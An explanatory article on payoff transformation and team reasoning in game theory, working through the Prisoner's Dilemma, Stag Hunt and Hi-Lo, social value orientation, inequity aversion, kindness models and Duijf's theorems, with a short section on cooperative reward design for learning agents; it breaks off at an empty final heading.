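# Payoff transformation and agency transformation in models of cooperative agents

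## Games, payoffs and two ways to model a cooperative agent

Payoff transformation and agency transformation are two ways of modelling an agent that cooperates. In a payoff transformation, the modeller changes what each individual wants, for instance by adding some concern for other people, but each still chooses alone. In an agency transformation, the modeller has each individual decide on behalf of the group, by looking for the combination of actions that is best for the group and then doing their own part in it. Economists and philosophers call this team reasoning.

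Both ideas belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. Economists and psychologists have long used altered payoffs to explain generosity and fairness in experiments. Team reasoning is less widely used. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, trace it to the moral theories of David Hodgson in 1967 and Donald Regan in 1980; Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden later developed it within game theory. The distinction also matters for software agents that learn by trial and error, because designers often alter these agents' rewards, or give them all the same reward, to make them cooperate.

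### Best replies and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. When two players have two actions each, a payoff matrix shows the game in four cells. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column, without knowing each other's choice. The first number in a cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

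The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden (2006) illustrate it with fishing in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*. Two people fish the same water, and next season's stock depends on how many fish they leave this season. Each can take a moderate amount (cooperate) or a large amount (defect). The payoffs are their catches over both seasons.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
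|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular action of the other player. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is the best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. Player 2 is in the same position, so two players who follow their dominant strategies get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Tossing a coin to decide who defects and who cooperates would give each an average of 2.5, which is also less than 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the game as a model of familiar situations in which rational, selfish agents find it hard to cooperate for their common good.

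A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither would gain by changing alone. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) repeats an argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for why equilibrium matters. Suppose a game has exactly one rational solution and the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Each player can then work out what the other will do. If the resulting combination were not an equilibrium, at least one player would knowingly be passing up a better reply, which would not be rational. Because the argument assumes a single rational solution, it does not help players choose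 among several equilibria.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

The Stag Hunt has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the story, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman use the following payoffs, from the game theorist Robert Aumann. The payoff for hunting hare is slightly lower when both players hunt hare, perhaps because they may chase the same one.

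| Stag Hunt | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each hunter's best reply is to match the other, since a hunter gets 9 for stag and 8 for hare if the other hunts stag, but 0 for stag and 7 for hare if the other hunts hare. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Neither action is dominant, so a hunter who wants the highest payoff has to judge what the other is likely to do.

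Two criteria for choosing between equilibria lead to different choices here. The payoff-dominant equilibrium (stag) is the one that is better for everyone. The risk-dominant equilibrium (hare) is the one that is safer when the others' choices are uncertain. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal can expect 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. Stag is the better choice only when the probability that the partner hunts stag exceeds seven eighths. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria, measured risk dominance by what each player would lose by switching while the other player did not. Each hunter would lose 1 by switching away from the stag equilibrium and 7 by switching away from the hare equilibrium. They multiplied the two players' losses, which gives 1 for stag and 49 for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

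Whether the two criteria conflict depends on the payoffs. Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014) uses a simpler version in which a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. If *s* is each hunter's share of a stag, *r* the value of a hare and *q* the payoff from hunting stag alone, stag is the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts stag exceeds (*r* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*). With a share worth 9, a hare worth 7 and nothing for the lone stag hunter, the threshold is about 78 per cent. If a hare is worth only 3, the threshold falls to a third, and stag is both the better equilibrium and the safer one.

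Aumann argued that in his version of the game, talking need not help the hunters settle on what to hunt. Each hunter gains if the other hunts stag, whatever she plans to hunt herself. She therefore has reason to announce "stag" even if she plans to hunt hare, so her announcement is no evidence of her plans. Harsanyi and Selten had earlier proposed, as an extra principle of rationality, that players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium wherever there is one. According to Gold and Colman, both men regarded this principle as a temporary workaround, and Aumann's argument later persuaded Harsanyi to give it up.

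The third game, Hi-Lo, removes the risk. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced it as a game of pure common interest, and Bacharach named it in the 1990s.

| Hi-Lo | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so their interests do not conflict. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria. High is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, since a player does better with High whenever the probability that the other chooses it exceeds one third. Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments. Even so, the standard assumptions do not imply that a rational player should choose High, because the best reply is to match whatever the other player chooses.

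Gold and Colman call cooperation altruistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it benefits the other player but lowers one's own payoff, and mutualistic in the Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo, where everyone gains immediately if cooperation succeeds. The distinction matters in practice because, as Gold points out, some of the situations that researchers have analysed as Prisoner's Dilemmas may be closer to Stag Hunts. People in a Stag Hunt already prefer the cooperative outcome, but they need a reason to expect that the others will do their part.

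### Material payoffs and utilities

The numbers in a matrix can stand for either material payoffs or utilities. Material payoffs are amounts of something that people normally want more of, such as money, points or fish. Utilities represent how a player ranks the outcomes, taking into account everything she cares about. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, describes the preferences that utilities represent as "total subjective comparative evaluations". If a player would feel guilty about exploiting a partner, her utilities already include the guilt.

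Suppose the numbers in the fishing game are dollars, and player 1 cares about the other player's dollars exactly as much as her own. She then values mutual cooperation at 6, either outcome in which only one player cooperates at 5, and mutual defection at 4. Cooperating is now her dominant strategy, so she does not face a Prisoner's Dilemma in utilities, although the dollar payoffs still form one.

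Some economists go further and define utility by choice, so that preferring an outcome just means choosing it. Hausman rejects this and argues that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the matrix represents player 1 as preferring that player 2 cooperate, even though player 1 never gets to choose what player 2 does.

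Showing that defection is dominant requires only the ranking of the payoffs, and Hausman notes that replacing a 4 with 12,468 would leave his version of the game unchanged. Calculations about uncertain partners also depend on the sizes of the payoffs. The threshold of seven eighths in the Stag Hunt, for example, makes sense only if the payoffs are utilities that a player can average over probabilities.

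When people play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate, according to a 1995 review that Gold and Sugden cite. The game theorist Ken Binmore denies that these people are cooperating rationally in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the matrix shows utilities, a rational player must defect, and Binmore calls the opposite conclusion "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, the cooperators must care about something besides their own money, and the analyst must first find the matrix that represents what they care about.

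On this view, a payoff transformation converts material payoffs into utilities. It is useful when an experimenter knows only how much money was at stake, but redundant if the matrix already contains utilities. Gold and Sugden accept Binmore's account of rationality but dispute his assumption that the decision-maker must be an individual. They read the numbers in a matrix as what each player wants to achieve if she thinks she is acting as an individual, and she may want something else as a member of a pair.

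### The two transformations

Pushing a car is one of Gold and Sugden's stock examples of a joint action. Suppose Ana's car has stalled and Ben, a stranger, is walking past. The car will move only if both push. Moving it adds 3 to Ana's payoff and nothing to Ben's, and pushing subtracts 1 from the payoff of anyone who does it. If both push, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets −1. If only one pushes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 0. If neither pushes, both get 0. If Ben counts only his own payoff, he will not push.

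A payoff transformation changes what each individual maximises, but each still chooses alone, based on what they expect the others to do. Suppose Ben cares about Ana's payoff as much as his own, so he values each outcome at the sum of the two. Both pushing the car is now worth 1 to him, one person pushing alone is worth −1, and nobody pushing is worth 0. He still asks, "What should I do?" If he expects Ana to push, he compares 1 with −1 and pushes. If he expects her not to push, he compares −1 with 0 and does not push. His concern for her gives him a reason to help, but only if he expects her to push too.

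An agency transformation changes who the decision is for. Ben now asks, "What should we do?" He compares the pair's four combinations of actions, using the same sums as before, and finds that both pushing is best. He then pushes because that is his part of the best combination. He treats Ana's action as half of what the pair is choosing, rather than as a fact to predict and reply to. In the simplest versions of the theory, Ben and Ana both think this way, and it is common knowledge that they do.

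Ben assigns the same numbers to the outcomes in both cases, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone which way he is reasoning. An agency transformation usually involves some change of payoffs as well, because the pair needs a way to rank its options and cannot use Ben's private payoffs. Gold and Sugden distinguish this change from the one Binmore has in mind, which goes from material payoffs to the payoffs that govern an individual's choice. They start with the payoffs that govern an individual's choice and change the unit of agency, ending with the payoffs that govern a group's choice.

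### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here a program, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by assigning a probability to each action. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. A matrix game played once is a very small case of this, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward, the payoff in the cell.

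When several agents learn at once, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others' policies keep changing. An action that brings a low reward early in training may therefore bring a high one later. In the Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner still acts at random gets an average of 7.5 for hunting hare and 4.5 for hunting stag, even though two agents that had both learned to hunt stag would get 9 each. Designers can try to encourage cooperation by adding some of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, or by giving every agent one common reward. Both methods change the payoffs, but they do not determine whether the trained agents respond to one another as individuals or carry out a plan for the group.

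This raises two questions. The first is whether altered payoffs can do everything that group-level reasoning can do. The second is whether trained agents choose individually with altered payoffs or choose a combination of actions for the whole group.

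## How payoff transformation works: given and effective payoffs

Psychologists who study payoff transformation distinguish given payoffs from effective payoffs. Given payoffs are set by the situation. Effective payoffs are the ones a person acts on after weighing other concerns, such as how much the partner gets or whether the split is fair. Theories differ in the rule that turns given payoffs into effective ones.

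### Origins

The economist Francis Edgeworth described a payoff transformation in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he supposed that a person might maximise his own utility plus some fraction of another person's. He called this fraction a coefficient of effective sympathy. A person with a coefficient of 0 is an egoist, while a person with a coefficient of 1 counts the other's happiness as much as his own, as a utilitarian would.

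In 1949, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch ran an experiment on cooperation and competition in which some groups of students earned a common grade, while members of other groups competed with one another for grades. In later experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, he kept the payoffs the same but varied the players' motives by telling them to care about their partner's winnings, to look after only themselves, or to try to beat their partner.

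It is difficult to infer motives from such games, because someone who defects may want more money or may want to finish ahead of her partner. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock addressed this by having people choose between pairs of amounts, one for themselves and one for another person, so that nobody had to guess what the other would do. The choices helped to separate three motives: maximising one's own gain, the joint gain, or one's lead over the other person.

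Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built these ideas into interdependence theory, a general account of social life, and named the given and effective matrices in their 1978 book. Their given payoffs include more than money. If a couple is choosing a film, for example, the given payoffs include how much each of them would enjoy it. The transformation brings in wider considerations, such as the other's enjoyment or the future of the relationship. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues use the theory to design rewards for learning agents. They make a point similar to Binmore's, that people act on their own effective matrices, so an analysis of the given matrix can mispredict what they do.

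### The first dilemma

Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the fishing game gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with simpler numbers.

| First dilemma, given payoffs | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 adds the other's payoff to her own after multiplying it by a weight *w*:

effective payoff = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

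If player 2 cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* to player 1 and defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is better when *w* is greater than 1/2. If player 2 defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is again better when *w* is greater than 1/2. Player 1's dominant strategy is therefore to cooperate when *w* is above 1/2 and to defect when it is below. At exactly 1/2, she is indifferent.

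The two conditions coincide because cooperating always costs player 1 one unit and always gives player 2 two units, whatever player 2 does. She is willing to pay the cost if two units for the other are worth more to her than one unit of her own. When both players have a weight of 1, the effective matrix looks like this:

| First dilemma, effective payoffs at *w* = 1 | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
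|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Both players now cooperate, and neither needs to trust the other. Each player's transformation changes only that player's payoffs, so if player 1 has a weight of 1 and player 2 has a weight of 0, player 1 still cooperates and player 2 defects. Player 1 receives no money, but she values this outcome at 3, whereas she would have valued the outcome of defecting at 2.

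In other dilemmas, the same formula can make a player's best choice depend on what she expects the other player to do. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A player with a weight of 1/2 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 4, so she cooperates if she expects cooperation. If she expects defection, cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 3, so she defects. For two such players, the effective payoffs form a Stag Hunt. With these given payoffs, cooperation becomes dominant only when the weight exceeds 1.

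### Four orientations and one angle

Social value orientation is a measure of how much weight a person puts on others' outcomes relative to her own. Researchers commonly distinguish four basic types for two players:

- An individualistic person maximises her own payoff.
- An altruistic person maximises the other's payoff.
- A cooperative person maximises the sum of the two.
- A competitive person maximises her own payoff minus the other's.

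Li and colleagues illustrate how the four types lead to different dominant strategies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first dilemma, player 1's effective payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's action, player 2's action | Individualistic | Altruistic | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| **Defect, cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
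| **Defect, defect** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cooperation is dominant for the altruistic and cooperative types, and defection is dominant for the individualistic and competitive types. An experimenter who sees only one choice in this game therefore cannot tell an altruist from someone who wants to maximise the total payoff, or a selfish player from one who wants to earn more than the other player.

A single angle can describe all four types and everything in between. If *θ* is the angle, the formula is:

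effective payoff = cos *θ* × own payoff + sin *θ* × other's payoff

At 0 degrees the weights are 1 and 0, the individualistic type. At 45 degrees they are equal, the cooperative type. At 90 degrees only the other's payoff counts, and at −45 degrees the weights are equal in size but the other's is negative. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change anyone's choice, so only their ratio matters. For angles between −90 and 90 degrees, the ratio of the other's weight to the person's own is the tangent of *θ*, which is the weight *w* from the first dilemma. Cooperation in that game becomes dominant at about 27 degrees, well below the 45 degrees at which the weights are equal.

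### Responding to the partner's earlier moves

The formulas so far convert each cell of the matrix separately. Kelley and Thibaut also described transformations that involve time. One player may move first, so that the other can respond to an actual choice instead of a guess. In a repeated game, a player may also base her choices on her partner's earlier moves. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies her partner's previous move.

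Such a player is in effect choosing between rules for the whole series of rounds, and the payoffs to these rules can differ greatly from the payoffs in a single round. Suppose two people play the first dilemma ten times and choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 20 each, while two constant defectors get 10 each. If a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12, and the tit-for-tat player gets 9. Each rule is now the best reply to itself, so even someone who cares only about her own total can have a reason to cooperate if she expects her partner to reciprocate.

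People with different orientations respond differently to a partner's past choices. In a 1975 experiment by Kuhlman and Marshello, described in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against partners with different strategies. Prosocial players, who favour high or equal joint outcomes, cooperated at high rates unless the partner consistently defected. Individualists cooperated only with a partner who played tit-for-tat, and competitors defected against every partner.

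### Inequity aversion

Behavior in the ultimatum game is hard to explain with fixed weights. A proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer can offer either 5 each or 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. A selfish responder accepts 2 because it is more than nothing. A responder with any positive concern for the proposer has even more reason to accept, since the proposer gains 8. Yet in experiments people often reject such offers.

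Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. In their model, a person with less than the other loses *α* for each unit of the gap, and a person with more loses *β* for each unit. For two players:

effective payoff = own payoff − *α* × (amount by which the other is ahead) − *β* × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

At most one of the two gaps is greater than zero in any outcome. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than *α*, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. With more than two players, each person compares herself with every other player and averages the losses, but she does not mind inequality among the others.

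A responder offered 2 out of 10 would get 6 less than the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6*α* to her, and she rejects the offer if *α* is greater than 1/3. A proposer who expects both offers to be accepted values the selfish one at 8 − 6*β* and the equal one at 5, so he offers an equal split if *β* is greater than 1/2. A spiteful responder who puts a weight below −1/4 on the proposer's payoff would also reject the selfish offer, but a proposer with such a weight would never prefer to share equally.

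In the first dilemma, inequity aversion makes cooperation depend on what the partner does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equal outcomes, so they keep their values of 2 and 1. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 − 3*β* and being exploited is worth −3*α*. If both parameters are 1/2, the effective matrix is:

| First dilemma with inequity aversion | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
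|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.5, −1.5 | 1, 1 |

A player now wants to match her partner's choice, so the game has two equilibria. Cooperating with a cooperator is the better reply whenever *β* exceeds 1/3. No value of *α* or *β* that the model allows makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector, because doing so lowers the player's own payoff and makes the two players' payoffs unequal.

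### Kindness

Orientation weights and inequity aversion depend only on who ends up with what. Matthew Rabin argued in 1993 that people also care about why others treated them as they did. He wanted a model that captured three observations: people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them, make sacrifices to punish those who are unkind, and do both more readily when the sacrifice is small.

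Rabin's model measures player 1's kindness by the payoff player 1 chooses for player 2, given what player 1 believes player 2 will do. The choice is kind if this payoff is above a benchmark and unkind if it is below. The benchmark is roughly the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs that player 1 could reasonably have given player 2. Player 2 forms a belief about player 1's kindness and gains extra utility from returning kindness for kindness or unkindness for unkindness.

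Suppose a proposer keeps 8 and offers 2 when he could have offered 5. If he expects the responder to accept, his offer is unkind because it falls below the midpoint of 3.5. If his only alternative had been to keep all 10, the midpoint would be 1 and the same offer would be kind. An inequity-averse responder has the same reason to reject the offer in both cases, while a responder of Rabin's type has a reason to punish the proposer only in the first.

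In the first dilemma, a player who expects cooperation can give the partner 2 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so cooperating is kind. If both expect cooperation, each wants to return the other's kindness, and when the stakes are small enough this outweighs the gain from defecting. A player who expects defection can give the partner 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so defecting is unkind. If both expect defection, each has a reason to defect in return, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however small the stakes. Rabin's effective payoffs are harder to calculate than the others because they depend on beliefs as well as actions, but each player still chooses alone.

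Reciprocity of this kind complicates measurement, because a person's concern for others may depend on who the others are. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) uses experiments to separate people's general preferences over how to divide money from their reactions to what they learn about the other person's intentions or past behaviour. Most measures of social value orientation aim at the general preferences, so the other person is a stranger the participant knows nothing about.

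### Measuring social value orientation

Researchers usually measure the orientation by asking people to divide money or points between themselves and a stranger. The ring measure, which Liebrand introduced in 1984, has 24 choices, each between two allocations. One item offers either 100 for oneself and 80 for the other, or 60 for oneself and nothing for the other. The researcher combines the chosen allocations into an angle.

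*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a shorter test, the slider measure. It has six main items, each a scale running from one allocation to another. On one scale, the person can choose 100 for herself and 50 for the other, 85 for each, or one of several points in between. The researcher averages what she gave herself and what she gave the other over the six items, then subtracts 50 from each average. Her score is the angle whose tangent is the other's result divided by her own. Someone who keeps 85 on average and gives 70 scores about 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 20/35.

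Murphy and colleagues classify people above 57.15 degrees as altruistic, those between 22.45 and 57.15 as prosocial, those between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, and those below −12.04 as competitive. The boundaries are uneven because the six items cover only part of the circle of possible allocations. A perfect altruist, for example, scores about 61 degrees rather than 90.

For the same reason, the angle on the slider measure does not directly estimate the weight *w*. The six scales connect four allocations: 85 each, 100 and 50, 50 and 100, and 85 and 15, with the person's own amount first. Someone who followed the simple weighted formula would choose an end of every scale, and anyone with a weight between about 0.43 and 1 would choose the same ends and score 37 degrees. A person with a weight of 0.45 would defect in the first dilemma and a person with a weight of 0.9 would cooperate,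 yet both would get that score. Someone who wants equal outcomes also scores about 37 degrees. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate the wish for equality from the wish for a high total.

Fifty-six people at a European university took the slider measure, the ring measure and an older nine-item test. Averaged over the three tests, about 59 per cent were prosocial and 35 per cent individualistic, with only a few competitors. When participants took the slider measure twice, their two angles correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the ring measure. This comparison somewhat favours the slider, since participants repeated it after one week and the ring measure after two. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent test with 88 students and a longer interval, also found that the slider gave the most stable results,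 but that it does not spread random answers evenly over the categories, so careless participants can distort the shares of each type.

### How well orientation predicts cooperation

People with more prosocial orientations cooperate more, but the relationship is modest. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30, which in a simple linear model accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants for their choices and 0.23 in studies that did. The paid studies are the better guide to what people do when cooperating means giving something up. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24, close to that in the paid studies, when 100 people took the slider measure and then played one anonymous Prisoner's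 Dilemma with a chance of being paid.

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, compared 51 personality traits across 770 studies of six economic games. Social value orientation had the strongest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 overall and 0.28 in social dilemmas. They caution that part of this may come from how researchers measure it, because they ask people to divide points with a stranger, which is much like playing one of the games. The correlation was close to zero for responders in the ultimatum game, who have no opportunity to exploit anyone.

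Expectations predict cooperation much better than orientation does. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between how much cooperation people expected from others and how much they cooperated themselves, about twice the correlation between orientation and cooperation (0.32). Prosocial people also expected more cooperation than others did, which accounted for nearly two fifths of the link between orientation and behaviour. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.68 among prosocial people and 0.58 among individualists and competitors taken together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

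These are correlations, so some people may have adjusted their stated expectations to justify what they did, or assumed that others were like themselves. Pletzer and colleagues think expectations do affect cooperation, partly because an earlier review of 104 studies found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. If they are right, a fixed weight on the other's payoff cannot fully explain behaviour in games like the first dilemma, where such a weight makes one action best whatever the partner does. Inequity aversion and kindness fit the pattern better because they give people a reason to cooperate with those who cooperate, but they do not explain how people form their expectations.

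## Why prosocial payoffs do not solve the Hi-Lo game

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ, so each player's best reply is always to match the other. Concern for the other player, dislike of inequality and the wish to return kindness can all change how much a player values an outcome, but they give her no reason to expect the other player to choose High rather than Low.

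### The circle

*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) describes two software companies whose programs customers are likely to use together. Each company must choose one of two technical standards without knowing the other's choice. The programs are compatible only if both companies choose the same standard, and one standard is twice as good for both. The better standard corresponds to High and the worse one to Low.

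Suppose the manager of the first company tries to reason her way to High. She has a reason to choose it if she has a reason to expect the other manager to choose it. He is rational too, so he will choose High if he has a reason to expect it from her. To predict his choice, she must work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality lets the managers continue this reasoning indefinitely, but it does not give either of them an initial reason to expect High.

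The same reasoning fits Low just as well. If each manager expects the other to choose Low, both will choose it and both expectations will be correct. In a third equilibrium, each manager chooses High with probability one third and Low with probability two thirds. Either action then yields an average payoff of 2/3, so neither manager gains by changing. This equilibrium is worse for both than settling on Low, but the standard assumptions do not exclude it.

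Both managers know that the best outcome is for both to choose High, but each controls only their own choice. A manager who chooses High while the other chooses Low gets 0, but would have got 1 by choosing Low.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert made the same argument about salience in 1989. An option is salient if it stands out from the others. Suppose two people each win 5 if both say "heads" or both say "tails", and nothing otherwise. When Schelling tried this game informally, 86 per cent of people chose heads. Gilbert accepted that salience guides people, but denied that it gives a rational player a reason to choose heads. Heads is the better choice only if the other person chooses it, and the other person has the same problem. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) extends her argument to Hi-Lo, where High stands out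 because it pays more.

### Weighting the other's payoff

Suppose a player puts a weight of *w* on the other's payoff. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so an outcome that gives each player *m* is worth *m* + *wm*, or (1 + *w*)*m*, to her. If both players have the same weight, the effective matrix is:

| Hi-Lo, effective payoffs | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
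| **Player 1 chooses High** | 2(1 + *w*), 2(1 + *w*) | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1 + *w*, 1 + *w* |

The transformed game is Hi-Lo with every payoff multiplied by the same number. A player who gives the other's payoff a weight of 1 values the two equilibria at 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. High is still her better choice only if she thinks the other player will choose High with a probability above one third. If the players have different weights, their payoffs are multiplied by different factors, but their best replies stay the same. Gold and Colman use weights that add up to 1, so the matrix does not change.

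An early version of this argument comes from moral philosophy. According to Gold and Sugden, David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 to argue that rule utilitarianism does not reduce to act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian puts a weight of 1 on everyone's payoff and does whatever produces the most total happiness given how other people behave. If two act utilitarians both choose Low, each does the most good she can given the other's choice. They would do more good if both followed a rule of choosing High.

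Bacharach argued in 1999 that team reasoning is more powerful than adopting the group's objective and then reasoning as an individual. A person who does the latter is a team benefactor. She wants what is best for the group but still chooses a best reply to what she expects others to do. Gold describes a proof by Bacharach that the best plan for a team is always an equilibrium among team benefactors, but that team benefactors can also have other equilibria. In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Low is one of these other equilibria.

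Colman made a similar argument against social psychologists who treated team reasoning as one more social value orientation, alongside altruism and competitiveness. One of them, Paul van Lange, had modelled cooperation as wanting to maximise a weighted sum of one's own payoff and the other player's. Colman applied this to a version of Hi-Lo with payoffs of 6 and 3. Adding the two players' payoffs changed these to 12 and 6, and the resulting game, which he called "Bloated Hi-Lo", poses the same coordination problem.

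### Duijf's three theorems

The philosopher Hein Duijf proved in 2021 that the problem affects whole families of payoff transformations. His three theorems cover inequity aversion, social value orientation and kindness, and their proofs depend on the same comparison. Both players choosing Low is an equilibrium unless at least one of them would rather switch to High while the other stays with Low. That switch reduces both players' given payoffs from 1 to 0. A payoff transformation therefore removes the Low equilibrium only if it makes at least one player prefer both getting 0 to both getting 1.

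The first theorem states that both choosing Low remains an equilibrium if each player prefers one equal distribution to another exactly when it gives everyone more. Every outcome of Hi-Lo is an equal distribution. Both choosing Low gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives each player 0, so neither player wants to switch. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse players meet the condition. Neither player is ever ahead of the other in Hi-Lo, so the terms for being ahead and being behind are zero, and the effective payoffs equal the given ones whatever the values of *α* and *β*.

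The second theorem shows that no combination of a weight on one's own payoff, a weight on the other's payoff, and inequity aversion can make both choosing High an equilibrium unless both choosing Low is one too. The inequity terms are again zero. If a player puts weight *a* on her own payoff and *b* on the other's, an outcome that gives each player *m* is worth (*a* + *b*)*m* to her. High is a best reply to High only if 2(*a* + *b*) is at least 0, so *a* + *b* cannot be negative. Replying to Low with Low is worth *a* + *b* to her, which is therefore at least as good as the 0 she gets from a mismatch. The same holds for the other player, so both choosing Low is an equilibrium.

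The proof allows negative weights. A competitive player gives her own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of −1, so she values every outcome of Hi-Lo equally, at 0. If a player would give up more than one unit to take one unit from the other, her weights sum to a negative number. She prefers a mismatch, which removes her reason to choose Low against Low but also her reason to choose High against High.

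Kindness needs a separate theorem because it depends on what a player could have done instead. Duijf's condition applies when an outcome gives every player at least as much as any other outcome in which at least one player keeps the same action. It requires that no player prefer any of those alternatives to the original outcome. When both players choose Low, the alternatives are the two mismatches. Each player gets 1 from the original outcome and 0 from a mismatch, so no player who meets the condition wants to switch. Both choosing High would be better, but it is not one of the alternatives because both players would have to change their actions.

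Rabin's model meets this condition. If player 2 chooses Low, player 1 can give her 1 by choosing Low or 0 by choosing High. Choosing Low is therefore not unkind, and whether it counts as kind depends on the benchmark. Player 2 has no unkindness to punish, and if she wants to return a kindness, switching to High would not do so, because it would reduce both players' payoffs from 1 to 0. Gold and Sugden had already made the arguments about inequality and kindness informally.

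These results do not rule out payoffs that depend on something other than the distribution of money or kindness of Rabin's type. One candidate is a form of morality in which a player gives weight *k* to what she would get if the other player made the same choice as she did, and weight 1 − *k* to her actual payoff. If the other player chooses Low, Low is worth 1 to her and High is worth 2*k*, because both choosing High would bring her 2. High is then better when *k* exceeds 1/2, and it is also better if the other player chooses High. According to *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (2017), morality can eliminate socially inefficient equilibria in coordination games, while altruism cannot. The theorems do not apply to the moral player because she values a mismatch more when she was the one who chose High, even though both players get nothing either way. Duijf himself constructed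 a payoff transformation that selects High, although Colman denies that it amounts to team reasoning.

### A dilemma that becomes a coordination problem

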